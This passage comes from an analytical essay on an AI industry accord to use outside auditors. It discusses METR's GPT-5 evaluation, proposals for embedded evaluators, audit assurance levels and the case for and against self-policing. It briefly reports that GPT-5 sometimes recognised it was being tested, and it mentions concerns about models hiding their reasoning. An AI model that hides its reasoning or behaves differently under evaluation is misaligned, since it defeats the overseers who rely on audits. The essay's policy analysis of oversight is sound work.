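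METR relied on those answers for its conclusion but could not verify them. It treated the written reasoning as useful evidence partly because OpenAI assured it that training had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. In that reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information.

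Removing the fee does not by itself make a review independent. METR does not take payment from developers for evaluations, yet OpenAI still decided what METR saw and could veto what METR published. We have no sign that OpenAI used that veto to suppress a finding, but readers of the report cannot rule it out.

### Proposals for stronger audits

Two weeks before he signed the accord, Amodei proposed something more ambitious. In an essay of 12 September, he called on the industry to slow down and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that they do. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary passages, but not passages that were merely unfavourable.

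Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, since no sensible auditor would publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, objects more convincingly that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The word "proprietary" could cover nearly anything about a model. An outside arbiter with access to the full text could settle disputes, so the company would no longer judge its own redactions.

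Both critics also worry about auditors who share an office with the people they audit. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays until the employees are almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The auditors who learn most from employees are probably also the ones who grow closest to them. American nuclear inspectors also work on site, but they are government employees and the regulator moves them to another plant after some years. AI auditors could rotate too if there were enough of them.

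Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest resembles the limited outside tests that developers already arrange. At the highest, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously and could detect deliberate deception, and their audits might be reliable enough to support an international treaty. The scale would show customers and legislators how much assurance an audit provided. A company could keep its promise under the accord by buying an audit at even the lowest level.

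Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further on authority by recommending mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to internal tests and assessments by qualified third parties. A government tester would meet most of the definition of independent review, because the developer would neither choose nor pay it. Microsoft has an interest in the proposal, since it competes with several of the signatories and a rule for only the most advanced models might burden them more. That is a reason to look closely at where the threshold lies, but not to reject the idea.

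### The case for the accord

The companies signed the accord within weeks of the summer's incidents, while Congress has failed for years to agree on a law. A bill would have needed majorities in both houses and the signature of a president who said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. If the realistic alternative was no law at all, a weak promise is an improvement, and it covers developers in every state. If a company later has no auditor, anyone who asks why can also point to its chief executive's signature.

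Another argument for the accord is that few officials have the expertise to run the tests. Trump said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity, and he has a point. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit an advanced model either, and a statute written now could lock in a poor method for a decade. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Companies do sometimes act without compulsion, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

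The accord could also prepare the way for legislation. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Many American companies hired auditors voluntarily before Congress made audits compulsory for listed companies in the 1930s. By then the accounting profession had its methods, so legislators didn't need to invent them. A year or two of voluntary AI audits could likewise produce methods for legislators to use, provided that people outside the boardroom can read enough of the reports to learn what works.

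### The case against it

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacks, arguing that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

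The accord might also leave the public worse off than no accord. A president who opposes new rules and senators who block a mandatory review can both cite it as proof that the problem is under control. Green makes a similar complaint about human reviewers, arguing that a weak check can make a bad system look safe. We can't tell whether the accord lost the Senate bill any votes, and the bill might well have failed anyway. The risk is greater once the companies can cite favourable reports by auditors they chose.

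Avani Desai makes the most detailed criticism, but has a commercial interest in the subject. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that provides AI assurance, and says so in the article. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped to design its controls to judge them. It could also hire a firm that agreed to leave the biggest risks out of its scope, and customers might then mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

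Stricter qualifications would bring business to established firms like Schellman and keep newcomers out. Edwards directs a consultancy and Chiodo has long experience as an auditor, so they may also benefit. Their criticisms are still sound, and each would apply to Schellman as much as to its competitors. Desai's list deserves more suspicion for what it omits, because the developer would still choose and pay its assessor. Under that arrangement, Gujarat's licensed auditors missed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit.
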